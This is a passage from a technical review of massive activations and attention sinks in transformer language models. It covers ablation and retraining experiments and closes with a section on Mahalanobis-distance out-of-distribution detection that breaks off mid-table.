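The last row applies if the fifth-largest entry in the model belongs to the same token. In all three cases, the next block receives a hidden state nearly orthogonal to the original, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.05.

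The edit also makes the hidden state's direction far easier to change. With the two large entries, the state's norm is about 2,970. Without them, it drops to about 19 in the Gaussian case. If a later block adds a perpendicular vector of norm 5, the original state turns by 0.1 degrees and the edited one by about 15. The original state's large norm helps explain why it stays almost the same for nearly 30 layers.

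### Models that tolerate zeroing

Owen and colleagues applied the same two edits to many more models, this time with the start marker included. Setting the entries to their means was nearly harmless in every model, but the effect of setting them to zero varied enormously between models. The table gives WikiText perplexity for some of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to means |
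|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

Sun and colleagues' conclusion that massive activations are important biases therefore holds for only some model families. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which ones. They noticed that zeroing the values tends to do more harm when they appear abruptly in the first few layers, although Gemma-7B is an exception.

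The method may explain part of this pattern. Both teams edited only the layer where the large values first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, nearly the whole value appears at once, so zeroing it there removes it permanently. In OPT models, the value builds up over many layers, and later layers can presumably add most of it back. A small effect in OPT therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't need its massive activations.

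When Owen and colleagues omitted the start marker, they found no massive activations in Gemma-7B or the two Gemma 2 models they examined, and perplexity rose steeply, from 6.38 to 122.60 in Gemma-2-9B. But zeroing the massive activations in Gemma-2-9B with the marker in place raised perplexity only to 7.09. Either the later layers restored the values or the marker matters for other reasons, so the increase in perplexity from omitting it isn't good evidence about massive activations alone.

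### Attention sinks

The first token was already known to matter for a different reason. When a model generates text, each attention head stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. The key determines how much attention the token receives, and the head adds the value to its output in proportion to that attention. Very long conversations exhaust the memory for these vectors. An obvious remedy is to keep only the vectors for the most recent tokens.

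Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tested this with LLaMA2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

| Stored tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model fails without the first few tokens, even when they are tens of thousands of tokens away. Their meaning hardly matters, since replacing them with line breaks works almost as well.

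Xiao and colleagues call these tokens attention sinks and attribute them to softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights. The weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant to the head, so the excess attention has to go somewhere. The first token can receive it because every later token can attend to the first. In LLaMA2-7B, the 4,096th token often gives more than half of its attention to the first token in every layer except the bottom two. If a sink receives half of the attention, deleting it doubles all the other weights.

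Models depend on the first tokens to very different degrees. LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with only recent tokens stored. Restoring the first token lowered it to 11.88, and restoring the first four lowered it to 9.59. Restoring the first token lowered MPT-7B's perplexity from 460 to 15, but Falcon-7B's only from 17.90 to 12.12.

There is no single definition of an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a rule that counts a token as a sink if it receives far more total attention than the average token, for example 1,000 times as much. Each token distributes one unit of attention, so the average total received is always 1. With a threshold of 1,000 times the average, a sink in a text of 4,096 tokens would need about a quarter of all attention, and no token could qualify in a text of fewer than 1,000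 tokens.

Sun and colleagues found that attention sinks and massive activations occur at the same tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the first token and the first full stop or line break from layer 3 onwards, immediately after the massive activations appear. In LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token has massive activations, only the first token attracts this much attention.

A possible explanation comes from the RMSNorm arithmetic. A head computes its keys and values from the normalised hidden state. For these tokens, two values dominate that state and barely change between texts, so the head computes nearly the same key and value each time. Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B these tokens' contribution to the attention output was nearly identical at every later position and very similar across texts, so attention to them in effect adds a constant vector.

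### Clamping three dimensions at every layer

If massive activations cause attention sinks, removing them should remove the sinks. Li tested this in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B (*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, July 2026). In each model, Li chose the three dimensions with the largest massive activations and fixed them after every layer, either at zero or at their median for that layer. Three random dimensions served as a control. The table shows the average share of attention on the first token, and the loss in nats.

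| Model | First-token attention before | After | Loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. In Llama, clamping the chosen dimensions raised the loss above 11.8, the loss from giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

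The attention sink disappeared only in Llama. This is good evidence that massive activations cause the sink in that model, and that GPT-2 and Pythia produce theirs in some other way. But the edit also badly damaged GPT-2 and Pythia, even though their sinks remained, so losing the sink can't be the only way it does harm.

Li's figures suggest that setting the four activations to zero made attention in Llama almost uniform. Li reports that the entropy, which measures how evenly attention is spread, rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats. The texts were 128 tokens long, so the average entropy would be about 3.88 nats if every token spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see. Li describes the effect as surgical because the attention from each token to itself (0.047 before, 0.044 after) and to the previous token (0.046 and 0.040) hardly changed. However, evenly spread attention would also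 give the token itself an average share of about 0.042. If only the sink had gone and the other weights had kept their proportions, each token's attention to itself would have roughly tripled.

Li attributes the difference between the models to architecture, since Llama uses RMSNorm and the other two use LayerNorm. This is only a guess, because there are just three models and they also differ in training data and size. Llama-3-8B is about 20 times the size of Pythia-410m.

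The edit is also much broader than Sun and colleagues'. It changes three dimensions at every token and after every layer, so it also removes anything those dimensions contribute at ordinary tokens. This could be why the edit harms GPT-2 so much even though zeroing the model's massive activations at one layer does almost nothing, but repeated removal could also explain the difference. Li used only eight sequences, but the changes are far too large for this to matter much.

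### Typical values for a particular token

At certain tokens in LLaMA2-7B, an entry of 2,557 is normal and zero would be abnormal. A check that pools all tokens will wrongly flag the 2,557 and accept the zero.

Suppose the reference set contains every token from many texts of 4,096 tokens, and one token in each text has the value 2,557 in a certain dimension. That dimension then has a mean of about 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 40 over the whole set, so the real value is 64 standard deviations from the mean, while zero is almost exactly at the mean. A norm check is misleading in the same way, because the real hidden state is around 150 times longer than an ordinary one, while the edited state has an ordinary length unless the fifth-largest entry is also at that token.

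Comparing the token only with its counterparts in other texts fixes this. Their values have a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, so zero is 18 standard deviations below the mean.

The counterparts are easy to find for the first token. But LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break, which can be at any position, and doesn't have them at later full stops. A reference set for these tokens therefore has to account for the preceding text as well as the token and its position.

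Even a correct comparison of an activation with its usual values doesn't predict how much changing it will damage the model. Zeroing massive activations moves them far from their usual values in both LLaMA2-7B and OPT-6.7B, but OPT-6.7B's perplexity stays at 10.99.

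## How massive activations form, and models trained without them

In LLaMA2-7B, a few entries at one or two tokens jump to values in the thousands at layer 2, and zeroing them ruins the model's predictions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how Llama and Qwen models produce such values. They then trained about 40 variants of a 7-billion-parameter model. Some variants predicted text as well as the original, with no entry above 200.

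### From injection to cancellation

LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, alternating between attention and feed-forward. Block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, adds the massive activations to the residual stream. Later blocks typically add 100 to 1,000 times less in the same dimensions, so the values stay almost unchanged. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the entries to their ordinary range.

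| Model | Blocks | Blocks that add the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Attention blocks have odd numbers, so in these models only feed-forward blocks add the values, while attention blocks sometimes help to cancel them.

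The cancellation shows that a model can delete old content from its stream when that content is predictable, as massive activations are.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

The feed-forward block in these models computes

F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the normalised hidden state, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. Each internal unit i of the block has a row aᵢ in W_gate and a row bᵢ in W_up, and contributes to output dimension k with weight wₖᵢ from W_down.

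Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in block 4 of LLaMA2-7B, SiLU hardly changes its input at the tokens that receive massive activations. If we replace SiLU(z) by z, output k becomes

yₖ ≈ Σᵢ wₖᵢ (aᵢ·x)(bᵢ·x) = xᵀ Sₖ x

where Sₖ is the symmetric part of the matrix Σᵢ wₖᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors s₁, s₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so we can write the output as a weighted sum of squares:

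xᵀ Sₖ x = λ₁(s₁·x)² + λ₂(s₂·x)² + …

For most output dimensions, no eigenvalue stands out. For the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, and we can drop the other terms. RMSNorm gives x a squared length of d, if we absorb its gain into the weights, so

yₖ ≈ λ(s·x)² = λ · d · cos²(s, x)

Suppose λ is 1 and d is 4,096. A random direction has a cosine of about 0.016 with s, which gives an output of about 1. A cosine of 0.1 gives 41, and a cosine of 0.8 gives 2,621. The block can therefore produce normal outputs for almost all tokens and very large ones for the few that line up with s.

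The dominant eigenvectors of the affected dimensions are nearly identical, so one trigger direction activates them all. This is probably because a few internal units have unusually large output weights, and their rows in W_gate and W_up are almost parallel. If a single unit i dominates, s is the direction of aᵢ, and λ for output k is wₖᵢ‖aᵢ‖‖bᵢ‖. The ratio between two massive activations at a token is then the ratio of two output weights, which explains why it stays fixed from token to token.

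*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) had already traced massive activations to a few units by editing the weights. The researchers took the five units in layer 2 of Llama-3-8B with the largest values at the start token and zeroed their rows in W_gate and W_up, about 0.0005% of the model's parameters. Average perplexity on three sets of text rose from 8.2 to 122.7. Keeping those five units and zeroing all the others in the layer raised perplexity only to 21.0 and lowered average accuracy on five tests from 73.0% to 71.0%. The contrast was weaker in Llama-3-70B, where keeping only five units cut accuracy from 80.1% to 59.4%.

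The normalisation before the feed-forward block also contributes. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block produces a much larger output for the first token than for the others, because the first token's values are concentrated in dimensions where the RMSNorm's learned gain is large. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplification.

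### Why almost any token works in first position

A block that amplifies one direction produces a massive activation only when a token's hidden state points in that direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary in first position, which is feasible because the first token's hidden state doesn't depend on any other token. Massive activations appeared for 31,887 of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 tokens, and for more than 98% of the vocabulary in each of the seven models they tested. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random initial values. At later positions, the same tokens rarely had massive activations.

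Their explanation is that the first token can attend only to itself, so each head gives it a weight of 1 and the attention block reduces to multiplication by one fixed matrix. This matrix turns nearly every first token towards the trigger direction. Full stops and line breaks can also attend almost entirely to themselves in several early heads, because their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned gains of RMSNorm and so become unusually large after normalisation.

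The fixed matrix explains why a first token is transformed the same way in every text, but not why other tokens don't form massive activations. A head's weights add up to 1, so a component that all tokens share passes through the head equally at any position. If the fixed matrix turns nearly all tokens towards the trigger, an average over many tokens should turn that way too. Heads at later positions must therefore give more weight to tokens whose contributions point elsewhere, and the account doesn't explain how this happens.

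The first position doesn't always trigger massive activations either. Oh and colleagues found that without a start marker, Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop. They moved to the marker when the researchers put it at the start, and appeared at both the full stop and the marker when the researchers put it after the full stop.

### How the large values attract attention

After normalisation, a token with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B has values of about 55 and −33 in two dimensions and close to zero in the rest. A head's key for this token is therefore close to 55 times one row of its key matrix minus 33 times another, so the key is practically a constant stored in the model's weights.

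A head becomes a sink head if its queries, the vectors it compares with the keys, match this constant key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional map of one sink head and one ordinary head. The map is weak evidence because they made it with t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances between groups of points. The claim that the key is constant doesn't rely on the map, because it follows directly from the arithmetic.

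### Whether one input dimension controls the effect

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute the amplifier account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They compared SiLU's inputs and outputs at the first token in six models. If SiLU left its input unchanged, their cosine similarity and length ratio would both be 1.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
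| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They conclude that the approximation holds only in LLaMA-2-7B and propose that a single dimension of the block's input controls the effect. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is dimension 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token and at most about 1 at the other tokens. Every other entry at the first token was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the block random vectors, massive activations appeared if the largest entry was in dimension 894, but not if it was in dimension 0 or 1742.

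Mao and colleagues also prove that as one input entry x grows, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. Only internal units with a positive gate contribute to this vector. One unit accounts for nearly all of it in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and two or three units do in the other models.

This result is still a quadratic amplifier with one dominant direction, which now lies along a coordinate axis. The failed approximation is a less serious problem because the table covers thousands of units and the output depends on only a few. In a Qwen model, SiLU can suppress most units and still leave the important ones nearly unchanged. The original derivation therefore fails for several models, but the quadratic form still holds.

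An experiment by Mao and colleagues also weakens the claim that a single dimension controls massive activations. They set dimension 894 of the first token to various values in LLaMA-3.2-1B and measured the average attention to that token in the next layer. The attention was 0.89 at the dimension's normal value of 8.8 and at every value tested down to −2.5, including zero. It fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. If the massive activations depended on this dimension alone, setting it to zero should have removed them. Either other dimensions can also trigger them, or the next layer's attention sink doesn't depend on them.

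### Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models from scratch, changing one thing at a time, to find which parts of the design cause massive activations. Tracing a finished model can't show this. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but the 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens they list total only 10 billion. For each model they report perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which one position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

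| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalisation for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| GELU feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
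| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Heads of 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Each setting has one reported result, so small differences between settings are weak evidence. Doubling the training tokens alone raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and halved the largest value to 1,848.

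Sandwich normalisation cut the largest value by a factor of seven, but attention sinks remained almost as common. It rescales each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so no entry of that output can exceed 64 before the learned gain is applied. A value of 520 therefore requires large gains or contributions from several blocks. This is consistent with Gemma 2, which uses sandwich normalisation and still has massive activations when a start marker is present.

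DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a bounded function that acts on each entry separately. One huge entry therefore can't shrink the others to produce the sparse, constant vector that sinks depend on in the pre-norm model. Yet sinks became more common, and the first token was still the default target, so large values are only one way for a model to build a sink. Perplexity was good, whereas Qiu and colleagues' attempt to replace RMSNorm with a similar function made training unstable and gave a much worse model.

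The variant with the smallest values normalises only the queries and keys, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that massive activations exist mainly to influence those two. Another possible explanation is that the feed-forward blocks in this variant read the hidden state without normalisation, so an entry in the thousands would disrupt them and training would tend to prevent it.

Massive activations can also form without the quadratic amplifier. A model with GELU blocks, which do not multiply two projections together, reached almost the same largest value. With linear blocks or attention alone, the values built up gradually over several layers and stayed below 700.

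The last row of the table seems to show the opposite separation, with enormous values but few sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained this model only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards and conclude that sinks mainly help with short contexts. But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and the model was never trained to predict tokens at those positions, which may partly explain the low ratio.

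### Gates and explicit biases

Xiao and colleagues argue that attention sinks exist to absorb a head's surplus attention. If so, a model that can directly reduce a head's output shouldn't need them.

Gated attention provides one, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied what its learned factors depend on.

| Gate depends on | Number of gates | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
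| Hidden state | One per output entry | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Hidden state | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Hidden state | One per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | One per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Attention sinks nearly vanish only when the gate depends on the current hidden state and can differ between heads. A fixed gate leaves most sinks in place. This is good evidence that sinks let a head switch off depending on the context. A single gate per token, shared by all heads, is a partial exception to the link between sinks and massive activations, because it removed most of the activations' size but left many sinks.

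Explicit attention biases are the other substitute. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models in which each attention head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), massive activations did not form in models with these biases. GPT-OSS, which has a related learned term that absorbs spare attention, also lacks massive activations.

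Giving heads an alternative to attention sinks may not be enough to prevent massive activations. Kaul and colleagues' modified softmax lets a head attend to nothing, but Vemula (2026) notes in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that it removes only the sinks, not the massive activations. Unlike the explicit biases, the modified softmax supplies no value vector. Perhaps some models use the first token to add a useful constant as well as to absorb unneeded attention.

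### Growth during training

Removing weight decay roughly tripled the largest value in the 7B model. McClendon and colleagues studied why in a model with 51 million parameters. They took a checkpoint from when the model's activations were near their peak and continued training with and without weight decay. The median size of the sink token's entries kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual falling one.

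They explain the peak as a balance. Let m be the size of the massive activation, and assume that the weights that write it grow in proportion to m. Weight decay shrinks those weights at a rate proportional to λm, where λ is now the decay coefficient. If the push from training weakens as c/m, growth stops when

c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ)

Quadrupling the weight decay should therefore halve the peak. When McClendon and colleagues varied the weight decay coefficient λ, the peak scaled as λ to a power between −0.51 and −0.57. However, they chose the c/m form to fit these same measurements, so the agreement isn't an independent test. The balance also doesn't explain why activation declined after the peak while the weights kept growing.

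The affected dimensions differ between training runs. In Pythia-410m, three runs with different random seeds had no dimension in common among their top three. Within the main run, the top three stopped changing after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Their share of the sink token's squared norm then rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end. No single dimension was essential at step 16,000, when removing one of the three lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

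The 51-million-parameter model never reached that stage. Its largest entry peaked at about 45, below the usual threshold of 100, and other entries were nearly as large. Its results may not apply to models in which two entries dominate a hidden state.

### A separate stream for the answer

Another proposal is that massive activations arise because the residual stream has to be both a scratchpad and the place the model reads its prediction from. Vemula tested this by splitting the stream in two. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream, and a gate copies some of its content into a protected stream, which blocks can add to but not erase from. By the end of training, the model predicts from the protected stream alone.

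The table shows results for models with 290 million parameters. The size ratio is the largest of the dimensions' average magnitudes over all tokens, divided by the median of those averages. Start concentration compares the most prominent dimension's magnitude at the first token with its average over all tokens.

| Stream | Size ratio | Start concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
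| Standard model with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, six times the penalty on copying | 6.3 | 4.69 |

Vemula concludes that the model must rely on massive activations because it rebuilds them wherever its output is read from. But the outlier could simply have been copied from the scratch stream to the protected stream along with everything else. The protected stream is a sum of transformed copies of the scratch stream, the transformation starts out as the identity, and the outlier is in dimension 22 of both streams. Training also doesn't clearly reward the model for filtering it out.

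The standard model is also a poor baseline because it has an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. Its start concentration of 1.01 means that its large dimension is about as large at the first token as elsewhere. Vemula also trained each version only once. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a separate answer stream is enough to remove large values, but it is weak evidence that models need them.

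### Hybrid models and the timing of the values

Many recent models use ordinary (full) attention in only some of their layers. The other layers use linear attention, which summarises earlier tokens in a state of fixed size and needs no softmax. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that large values in these hybrids peak immediately before each full-attention layer. This held in at least 99.4% of cases in models where one layer in twelve uses full attention.

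Between the peaks, the size of the massive activations depends on the spacing of the full-attention layers. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, the intermediate layers kept 18% of the peak size when one layer in twelve used full attention, 27% with one in six and 78% with one in three. Full attention in every layer gives the usual long plateau. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear.

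Su and colleagues also trained small hybrid models with a single full-attention layer at different depths, and the peak moved with that layer. In a larger model, they tracked one entry and found that layer 11 added the value, then layer 12, a full-attention layer, used its token as a sink and cancelled most of the value. The value appears just in time for softmax attention and then mostly disappears, which suggests that it is more than a side effect of adding up block outputs.

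In six hybrids, Su and colleagues zeroed the four largest entries of the first token before every full-attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Retrieval accuracy fell most, from 36.9% to 4.3% on one test of finding a detail in a long text. Zeroing four random entries had little effect. Zeroing large entries also makes the next normalisation scale up the rest of the vector, which could have caused the drop. But accuracy still fell substantially when they held the normalisation's divisor at its original value.

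The reverse edit, which keeps the large values high between full-attention layers, raised average accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3% to 37.1% without retraining. It requires a normal run of the model first to supply the values, so it is more useful as evidence than as a practical method.

Output gates on the full-attention layers shrank the peaks but didn't remove them, and Qwen3.5, which has such gates, still shows the pattern. The typical first-token hidden state in a current hybrid model can therefore change sharply from one layer to the next.

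### Useful, gradient-regulating or incidental

A third account concerns training rather than prediction. As McClendon and colleagues describe it, Chen, Lin and Yao argued in 2026 that a sink accumulates training signals from all the tokens that attend to it. Normalisation divides by the root mean square of the hidden state, and its derivative contains the same division:

gradient at the hidden state ≤ largest gain × gradient at the normalised output / RMS(h)

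A sink token with a very large root mean square receives a smaller gradient. Chen, Lin and Yao tested their theory by weakening the gradient that flows through the attention values. Massive activations shrank while sinks remained, as the theory predicts, and this result is the best evidence for it.

McClendon and colleagues' check adds little evidence. They removed large entries one at a time and found that the gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. But removing the largest entry changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the product would have stayed in a similar range even if the gradient hadn't changed. The inequality also sets only a minimum size for a given amount of damping, so it can't explain why massive activations stop growing at 500 in one model and 12,000 in another.

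DynamicTanh fits the gradient account because the function is almost flat for large inputs, so moderately large entries are enough to block most of the gradient. Sandwich normalisation fits less well, because the model that used it had almost as many sinks and the same input normalisation, but much smaller values. The extra normalisation might limit the gradients in some other way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

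Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard the overlap between massive activations and sinks as incidental, a by-product of pre-norm that models use but don't need. The retraining results support this for models in general, and the low perplexity of gated models shows that training can avoid dependence on massive activations. In a finished pre-norm model, however, the attention heads have learned to depend on these activations, as the large losses from zeroing them show.

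Shi and colleagues argue that the constant vector makes attention too rigid, and they masked some of the attention-input dimensions that have large normalisation gains. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised scores on five tests by 0.1 to 0.9 points without further training. The improvements are small, but they suggest that a somewhat weaker sink can work better than the one the model learned.

The strongest arguments that massive activations are necessary are about attention sinks. Vemula cites work that explains sinks as a way to keep tokens' information from mixing too much, and a proof that softmax models need sinks for certain tasks that depend on a trigger. Neither implies that a model needs residual-stream entries in the thousands. The 7B model with DynamicTanh had more sinks than the pre-norm original, but its largest entry was 153.

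## Detecting unusual text from hidden-state distances

Distance scores have been used longest for out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging inputs that differ from a model's usual text, such as a chat log given to a news summariser.

### A summariser trained on BBC news

The main early test on models that generate text comes from Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned PEGASUS-large, a summarisation model, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. The model's encoder reads the article and its decoder writes the summary. They averaged the encoder's final-layer hidden states over all tokens to get one vector per article, and did the same with the decoder's states to get one per summary. They then fitted one Gaussian to the vectors for 10,000 training articles and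 another to those for the reference summaries, and scored new texts by their squared Mahalanobis distance from these Gaussians.

The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a random text from another source scores higher than a random BBC text. Guessing gives 0.5. The next subsection explains the relative distance.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publishers) | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chat dialogues |
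|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Article, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Article, relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Article, trained classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Summary, Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Summary, relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

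Perplexity does worse than guessing at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles as unusual, so the model was usually more confident about its summaries of these articles than about its summaries of BBC ones. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can have a low perplexity even though it is a bad summary.

The classifier is a logistic regression trained to tell BBC articles from general web text. Its score of 0.997 on CNN and Daily Mail shows that the averaged vectors contain an almost perfect signal, which the Gaussian distances capture only partly. The relative distance is better than the classifier at ranking other news below chats and forum posts, which the classifier tends not to distinguish.

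Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *AP-OOD*. Their Mahalanobis result for CNN and Daily Mail articles (0.690) was similar to the original, but their result for the summaries was only 0.627, compared with 0.944 in the original. The gap may be because the original fitted its summary Gaussian to human-written summaries, while the repetition seems to have used generated ones.

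Ren and colleagues also tested an English-to-French translation model on nine other sets of text. Perplexity scored below 0.5 on six of them. The relative distance of the input scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight sets, but only 0.389 on legal text. The legal set shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated it well. The legal text was called "out-of-distribution" because it came from a different collection, which doesn't mean it was unusual for the model.

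For familiar text, the distance is also a weak predictor of output quality. On BBC articles, the rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.053 for the summary's relative distance and 0.256 for perplexity. When three other sources were included, the correlations were 0.385 for distance and 0.300 for perplexity, and adding the two scores' percentile ranks gave 0.415.

### Subtracting a background distance

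The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term for each uncorrelated direction:

D² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d

Here lᵢ is the displacement from the mean along direction i, and λᵢ is the variance along that direction. For reference states, each term averages 1, whatever its variance. Thousands of low-variance directions can therefore outweigh a few high-variance ones in the sum.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this problem in an image classifier. Pictures from an unfamiliar collection were clearly further from the mean in the 120 directions with the most variance, but not in the rest. The remaining directions added so much to both totals that the AUROC was only 0.75. Their remedy was to subtract the distance to a second, broader Gaussian:

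relative distance = D²_in − D²_background

The logarithm of a Gaussian's density is a constant minus D²/2, so

D²_in − D²_background = 2 log(p_background / p_in) + constant

The relative distance therefore measures how much likelier a vector is under the background than under the in-domain data. If the two Gaussians have the same mean and the same perpendicular directions, it is

Σᵢ lᵢ² (1/λᵢ − 1/λᵢ,background)

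A direction with equal variance in both sets contributes nothing, and a direction in which the background varies more has a positive weight.

For example, suppose in-domain vectors have 1,024 entries and a variance of 1 in every direction. The background has a variance of 16 in ten directions, because domains differ there, and 1 in the others. Texts from another domain are shifted by 3 in each of the ten directions, which raises their expected D² from 1,024 to 1,114. But D² has a standard deviation of about 45 for in-domain texts, so the AUROC is only about 0.91. In the relative distance, the other 1,014 directions cancel. It averages about 9 for in-domain texts and 94 for texts from the other domain, and its AUROC is almost 1.

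The subtraction raised the image classifier's AUROC to 0.81. For a pre-trained BERT detecting requests outside a dialogue system's known categories, it raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the known categories, BERT scored about 0.98 with or without the subtraction. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes most directions informative, which leaves less noise to cancel.

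The 2021 work used the whole training set as the background and fitted the in-domain Gaussians to its individual classes. The summariser has no classes, so the 2022 work used 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web text, as the background. That work treats negative scores as in-domain and positive ones as out-of-distribution. But because of the constant in the formula, the two likelihoods aren't equal at a score of zero. In the example above, they are equal at about 28, and no score is negative. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one, and it should be set using separate in-domain texts.

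The method is still in use. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to individual layers of language models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes it among its measures of uncertainty.

### Estimating the covariance from few samples

The Mahalanobis distance needs the inverse of the covariance, which is hard to estimate in many dimensions. A finite sample will make some directions look less variable than they are, and the inverse gives those directions too much weight. For Gaussian data with d dimensions and n reference states, the average D² of a new state from the same distribution is roughly

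d · (n − 1) / (n − d − 2)

The reference states themselves average just under d. With 1,024 dimensions, the gap can be enormous:

| Reference states | Average D², reference states | Average D², new states |
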